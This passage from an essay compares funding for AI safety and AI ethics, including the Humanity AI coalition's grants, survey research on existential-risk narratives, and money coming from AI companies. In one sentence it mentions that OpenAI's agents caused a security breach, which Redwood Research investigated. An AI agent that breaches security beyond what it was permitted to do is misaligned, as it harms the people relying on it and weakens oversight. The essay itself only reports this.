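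Chen takes his precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American prisons. The Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and it defined their right to safety as freedom from "lawless violence", which implied that lawful violence was acceptable. Reformers ended up asking whether the police had followed the correct procedure, and the government modernised police forces that later filled the prisons. Chen expected something similar with AI, where campaigners would win audits and reporting requirements but lose the chance to challenge surveillance and the declining power of workers. *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic* (2024) gives the example of software that sets gig workers' pay to suit the platform's profits. Such software could pass every audit and still leave workers with too little to live on.

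More money for ethics would not answer this objection if it were labeled as safety funding. But Chen relies on a single historical analogy, and audits can also help radical reformers. A campaigner who wants to ban a hiring system will have a stronger case with an audit that shows whom the system rejects.

The claim about attention is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Each participant read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. Depending on the study, everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing each danger or benefit, how likely that outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

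Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not reliably make them less worried about immediate harms, which they considered more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read. The one sign of distraction came in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest study found no such effect. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the result. Hoes and Gilardi are more accurate in the text, where they report no consistent evidence of distraction.

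Safety advocates have welcomed the result. A post on the forum LessWrong quotes it under the title *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*. Campaigners also have little reason to focus on extinction alone. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes message tests with 1,063 people in which risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise the public, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

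These findings are weak evidence about grants. Hoes and Gilardi's participants could rate every danger ten out of ten, but a foundation with $10 million to spend has less for one danger if it gives more to another. The participants also answered straight after reading a few headlines, whereas grantmakers spend years among advisers and applicants who may all share one view of the problem. A handful of donors provide most of the private money for AI safety, so budgets could change completely while public opinion stayed the same.

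The number of published papers is a better, though still indirect, guide to resources. In Silva and Oduro's data, safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Ethics stayed at roughly 5% to 7%, and because the conferences were growing quickly, the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled. So safety's rise did not shrink ethics research overall. At the general machine-learning and language conferences, however, the ethics share fell to 4.2% in 2025. Nobody can tell from these counts how much ethics research there would have been without safety's growth.

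Whether a safety grant costs AI ethics anything depends on what the donor would otherwise have funded. If Coefficient Giving spent less on AI safety, the money would be more likely to buy malaria nets than a bias audit. Alarm about extinction may even have brought AI ethics some money, since Omidyar Network presented its 2023 grants as a response to that alarm. The distraction argument is more plausible for institutions that have to cover all of AI from one budget, such as research councils or government agencies, and for foundations that are new to the subject and have not yet chosen a side.

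### The cost of a wider definition

Safety researchers also fear losing out. Yudkowsky suspected that bias researchers wanted to take over the word "safety", which was an extreme version of this fear, but Albergotti found milder ones in 2024. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, thought people should name the problem they mean, so that someone worried about deepfakes talks about deepfakes. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, was harsher, saying the confusion over terms benefited people who were obsessed with diversity and good at navigating bureaucracies.

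A person who attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee warned that using one term for both preventing biological weapons and moderating online speech could lead conservatives to regard all of AI safety as "woke AI" and withdraw their support. Preventing biological weapons has support from both parties, while moderating online speech does not. Albergotti also argued that joining the fields would be like requiring the American workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions too, more than any agency has the staff to do well.

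Alondra Nelson replied that the broader concerns also have some bipartisan support, citing young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers. She is probably right about those three, but they are easier to agree on than racial bias, which Solana and the others mostly had in mind.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The government had in effect adopted Aguirre's advice to be precise by keeping research on catastrophic misuse and dropping work on bias.

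The case only partly supports the dilution argument. It suggests that governments drop bias first when they want to look serious about danger. But Nelson had complained in 2024 that the British institute was too narrow from the beginning, so a broad definition can hardly have weakened it. The government kept the present harms that police deal with, such as criminals' use of AI for fraud and to make images of child abuse, and dropped bias, a central concern of AI ethics. It therefore did not separate future risks from present ones.

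A wider definition might change research less than either side expects. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro identified were mainly about keeping control of AI systems, scheming by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Almost three-quarters were about interpretability, training models to behave as intended, or red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Silva and Oduro's conclusion that safety researchers hardly study the catastrophes they warn about is unfair, because the popular topics are also tools for preventing catastrophe, and the count leaves out preprints, where much safety research appears. Still, people can also use most of this work against ordinary harms, and it would continue under either definition.

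The companies building the most advanced models mostly use the narrow definition. Silva and Oduro note that these companies' published safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most contain no threshold for discrimination. Cohere and NVIDIA are exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and refers such cases to an independent AI ethics committee. A company can therefore cover both kinds of harm in one document and assign them to different people.

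## Humanity AI and other foundation coalitions

A group of foundations could cover both kinds of harm under one commitment, as NVIDIA has done. American foundations have made two large joint commitments on AI since 2023. Most of the grants they have itemised went to AI ethics organisations or to groups outside both fields.

### The pledge of November 2023

On 1 November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million to reduce the harms of AI and promote its responsible use. Vice President Harris announced the pledge in London as the first international summit on AI safety opened. Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023) lists the members as the Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Kapor, Mozilla and Heising-Simons foundations, the Open Society Foundations, Omidyar Network, Democracy Fund and Wallace Global Fund. Each kept its own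 money instead of pooling it, and agreed to direct it towards five needs that Harris had named: protecting democracy and rights, using AI for public benefit, strengthening workers' position, making models and companies more transparent and accountable, and writing international rules.

The fourth need also included interpretability, a term from AI safety. But the projects the foundations described under this need dealt with bias, disclosure by companies and monopoly power, and none involved studying the inside of a model. Michele Jawando of Omidyar Network spoke of steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms", and the group mentioned threats to national and international security. Neither point led to a programme that a safety researcher could obviously apply to.

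Some of the $200 million was probably not new money. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* describes the sum as money the ten funders "collectively have" invested in the field, which sounds like a count of existing grants. Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* also reports that members had already begun distributing grants, although Axios treated Omidyar's $30 million that December as the first instalment.

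### How Humanity AI is organised

Six of the ten (Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard) then joined the Doris Duke, Lumina and Mellon foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment in a larger effort, Humanity AI. They launched it on 14 October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. MacArthur and Omidyar chair it. Every member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The list partly reflects what the members already funded, since Mellon has long supported the humanities and Lumina education.

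Members of the coalition can make grants from their own budgets and count them towards its goals, which is called aligned grantmaking. They also pay into a pooled fund, from which they make grants jointly. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that manages money for other donors, holds the fund. If Mellon paid a writers' group to campaign against the unlicensed use of books in AI training, that would be an aligned grant. Mellon would have the final say, though Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* reports that members give each other input. If Mellon put the same money into the pool, it might go to a privacy organisation that Mellon would not have chosen. So even among the foundations, only the pooled money is fully shared.

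Nobody has published how much of the $500 million is new. The MacArthur Foundation said at the launch that members would "drive new investments", without separating these from grants they would have made anyway. The pooled money is probably new, since the Associated Press' *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence with $500 million* describes it that way. It is less certain that the aligned money is new. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, told the Associated Press that the foundation was increasing its grant to the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalists, and in such cases only the increase is new. A foundation that already spent $10 million a year on technology groups could relabel five years of those grants and contribute $50 million to the pledge without increasing its spending. There is no evidence that any member has done this, but outsiders cannot check.

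### What the grants pay for

MacArthur announced $10 million of aligned grants to eight organisations. The AI Now Institute, which argues that AI companies should answer to the public, received $2 million for its work on national security. The Brookings Institution received $2 million to advise policymakers, and the London School of Economics received $2 million for a forum on AI and social science. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth received $1 million to measure AI's effects on the economy and workers. The Pulitzer Center and New America also received $1 million each, and Data & Society and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group received $500,000 each.

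The first pooled grants followed in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* names ten organisations that received $500,000 each. They include the Center for Democracy and Technology, for work on civil liberties, and Student Defense, for guidance to colleges adopting AI. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by Data & Society to give communities a say in how AI is built and used, starting with meetings in public libraries. The remaining $10 million was set aside for an open competition.

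Two of these recipients have been prominent critics of AI safety. DAIR is Timnit Gebru's institute, and Data & Society employs Brian Chen, who warned campaigners against accepting "safety" as the goal of policy. The grants make sense for foundations that care about accountability and civil rights, but they strengthen the ethics side in its dispute with AI safety.

Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million competition on 10 September for projects in education, labour, and the humanities and arts, but not democracy or security. The *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) allowed American nonprofits to request between $75,000 and $1 million and required the people most affected by the technology to lead the work. For example, artists might campaign against a use of AI they dislike, or workers might negotiate rules for it. Research-only projects were ineligible.

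Applications closed on 21 October, and Humanity AI does not appear to have announced any winners by early December. It has not named any new members either. Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026), which introduced the coalition's first executive director in July, referred to a "growing number" of funding partners, but the September announcement names only the ten founders.

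### The pledge beside safety funding

The $500 million averages $100 million a year over five years, or $10 million a year from each member. Members have publicly itemised much less than that.

| Humanity AI money | Amount | Share of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled grants awarded in May 2026 | $8 million | 1.6% |
| Pooled money for the open call | $10 million | 2.0% |
| All pooled money announced | $18 million | 3.6% |
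| MacArthur's aligned grants | $10 million | 2.0% |

The coalition has not necessarily fallen behind. The table omits the other nine members' aligned grants, and a new fund without a director could hardly have spent a fifth of its money in the first year. But the jointly controlled fund is small. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a single grant of $36 million from Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research, twice the total pooled money announced so far.

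Even the full $100 million a year is less than a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, and about a twentieth of Manifund's estimate for all safety funders. In *Closing the Gap* (2026), an essay on how donors keep the two fields apart, Brad LeClerc called the pledge about four times Open Philanthropy's annual spending on AI safety, but this compares five years of Humanity AI's money with one year of Open Philanthropy's. LeClerc's own figure for Open Philanthropy in 2025, $130 million, is more than Humanity AI's $100 million a year.

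The $100 million is also a poor measure of the budget for AI ethics. Some of it will pay for art projects or college guidance that few ethics researchers would consider part of their field, and the figure excludes their university and public funding. Humanity AI has probably made the funding gap a little smaller than it would otherwise have been, but growth in safety funding has widened it by far more.

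### AI safety within Humanity AI

The founders of Humanity AI presented the coalition as a response to the AI industry, not as a way to reconcile AI safety and AI ethics. Their launch statement did not mention the rivalry. Palfrey said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them". It would be unfair to call Humanity AI a failure for not reconciling the two fields, since it never promised to, but anyone who cites it as evidence that the rivalry is ending needs to show that safety researchers are getting some of the money.

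Safety work is most likely to fit under the "security" area. The founders' statement on MacArthur's website mentions risks to national security in passing, but its examples are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) describes security more broadly, including AI risks to critical sectors such as energy. Safety researchers worry about severe harms such as an attack on a power grid, so a safety organisation could reasonably apply under Omidyar's description but would have a harder time under MacArthur's.

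None of the pooled grants is described as funding work on alignment or preventing loss of control. The Council on Foreign Relations' grant is for policy analysis of "consequential AI issues", which could include either. AI Now's national security work under MacArthur's aligned grant is also a borderline case, because it involves powerful institutions and serious danger but not necessarily systems that escape control.

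Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, comes closest to being a grantee that works on both sides. In announcing its $500,000 grant, Partnership on AI (2026) said it works on how AI can raise workers' incomes, how people can tell authentic media from fakes, and how to assess AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) early enough for precautions to be useful. Testing agents before release is a central activity in AI safety, so Partnership on AI can spend Humanity AI's money on a safety question, though the grant is officially for bringing different groups together and producing joint research. Its board includes people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, as well as Lori McGlinchey, who directs Ford's technology programme. Ford therefore helped to fund an organisation it already knew well, which is common in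 philanthropy and doesn't suggest a search for new partners in AI safety.

Safety researchers may still benefit indirectly from grants that the members made for other reasons. A journalist with Pulitzer Center support could investigate a laboratory that ignored its own test results, and a law that makes companies accountable for discrimination may also make them accountable for an accident.

### Donors that work with both sides

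Before Humanity AI existed, AI safety and AI ethics funders had already supported some of the same work. EleutherAI, a small nonprofit laboratory, studies how AI systems reach their decisions, maintains public training datasets and contributes to policy on safety and transparency. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), its backers include both Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network. Both donors could support it because its tools are useful for either concern, since the same research might help people find a hidden prejudice or a hidden goal in a model.

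However, EleutherAI's annual budget was under $3 million, less than 1% of what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. EleutherAI's funding shows that the two kinds of donor can find the same organisation worthwhile, but not that they plan their spending together, since two donors can support one laboratory for separate reasons without speaking to each other.

Omidyar is involved in most of the cases that bridge AI safety and AI ethics. It paid for the public "alignment assemblies" in 2023 and took an ownership stake in Anthropic in 2024 with the stated aim of protecting the company's ethical commitments. It also sits on the steering committee of the Pro-Human AI Coalition with the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Less than three years earlier, Omidyar had said its grants put immediate risks ahead of existential ones. Omidyar's cooperation is the clearest sign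 of reconciliation among the major donors, but it is weak evidence about the other nine members of Humanity AI.

The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than fifty member organisations and wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Its founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, which wants people to control their own data online. The slogan lists fairness separately from safety, which fits Aguirre's earlier advice to be precise. The steering committee also includes Mila, the Quebec research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded.

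This coalition is closer than Humanity AI to the alliance that Gideon Futerman proposed in 2023, both in its membership and in its choice of opponent. Its five programmes cover policy, the design of alternative AI systems, work with countries other than the United States and China, public messaging, and markets. None of them makes grants, so a union and a safety institute that both belong to the coalition can still depend on different donors for their salaries.

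The Future of Life Institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*, from March 2026, requires even less of its supporters. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Public Citizen, which later sued the AI companies. This impressive range supports Stix and Maas's view that people can agree on a policy for different reasons. It does not show whether any of these groups would give up part of its budget for another's cause.

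### Money from the AI companies

The largest new sources of money are in the AI industry, and they don't follow the division between safety and ethics. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) names 163 American nonprofits that will share $50 million, nearly three times the pooled money Humanity AI has announced. One grantee, JustFix, is exploring AI tools to help renters deal with eviction. Another, the Nashville Jazz Workshop, plans to make its concert archive searchable. The OpenAI Foundation is helping these groups find uses for AI. Humanity AI wants to reach similar groups, but its open call excludes projects that mainly promote adoption and welcomes people who want to resist the technology. Neither programme is for safety research, and the OpenAI Foundation's does little for ethics research either.

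The Gates Foundation's coalition is similar in this respect. Its sixty partners include Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, reports that the coalition aims to make AI work better in neglected languages. The project addresses a frequent complaint of ethics researchers, that training data is unrepresentative, but its main purpose is access. Humanity AI could usefully copy the coalition's secretariat, which will track what each partner has committed.

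Anthropic could give far more than these coalitions. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company will put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $100 billion if the company is worth $2 trillion. Anthropic intends to keep much of its safety and interpretability research inside the company, and it has mentioned AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of the fund. It had already committed $200 million to that subject, twice what Humanity AI expects to spend on all five of its areas in a year. If the fund also supports work on jobs, a company closely associated with AI safety could give more to work on labour than the foundations that criticise its power.

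Accepting such money is a problem for people whose job is to criticise the companies. As Stan points out, independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the AI companies' share prices. Her example is Redwood Research, which investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents and relies on funding from Coefficient. Coefficient's chief executive expects much of the next wave of philanthropy to come from AI fortunes. Ford and MacArthur have large endowments and are less exposed, so they have good reason to keep paying for independent research even when richer donors arrive.

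### Projects that fit neither set of donors

LeClerc thinks donors are a large part of why the two fields remain apart. He imagines a researcher who wants to use interpretability to find out how a language model encodes racial bias. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals listed 21 research directions, and he doubts a project about racial justice would match any. Humanity AI's five areas do not mention interpretability, and he expects the technical method to baffle its reviewers. The researcher would have to play down the bias when applying to Open Philanthropy and the method when applying to Humanity AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini made a similar complaint about safety funders, and LeClerc adds that the ethics funders may be no more welcoming.

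He also thinks donors help keep the quarrel going. An ethics researcher who says existential risk is a distraction gives progressive foundations a reason to fund ethics, and a safety researcher who calls ethics work vague gives technical donors a reason to fund safety. This matters even if everyone is sincere. If donors prefer applicants who share their view of the other field, those applicants will get more grants and have more students.

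This is plausible, but LeClerc has not shown that funding caused the separation. He relies on the co-authorship figures, but researchers who trained in different disciplines and attend different conferences would mostly write with their own colleagues whoever funded them. He also cites no application that both kinds of donor turned down. EleutherAI is a small counterexample to his strongest claim, that no funding rewards work across the divide, though general-purpose tools are easier for both donors to support than a project openly about race.

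Humanity AI issued its call for proposals after LeClerc wrote, and the terms are somewhat better than he feared. They allow technical work, including audits, datasets and evaluations centred on neglected communities. They also favour open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine from the inside. Suppose a nonprofit run by teachers suspects that such a model gives lower marks to pupils who write in African American English. It could probably apply for money to hire an interpretability researcher, trace the problem inside the model and press the school district for a remedy. If the same researcher applied alone to study how language models represent dialects, the project would be ineligible as pure research.

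The gap LeClerc describes exists, but it is narrower than he says. It mostly affects basic research with no community partner and projects whose social purpose is too prominent for a safety fund. Rewriting the terms would help only if the donors also had people who could judge the applications. Muehlhauser, of Coefficient, complains that too few people can vet safety projects, and even fewer could assess both an analysis of a model's internal workings and a teachers' campaign.
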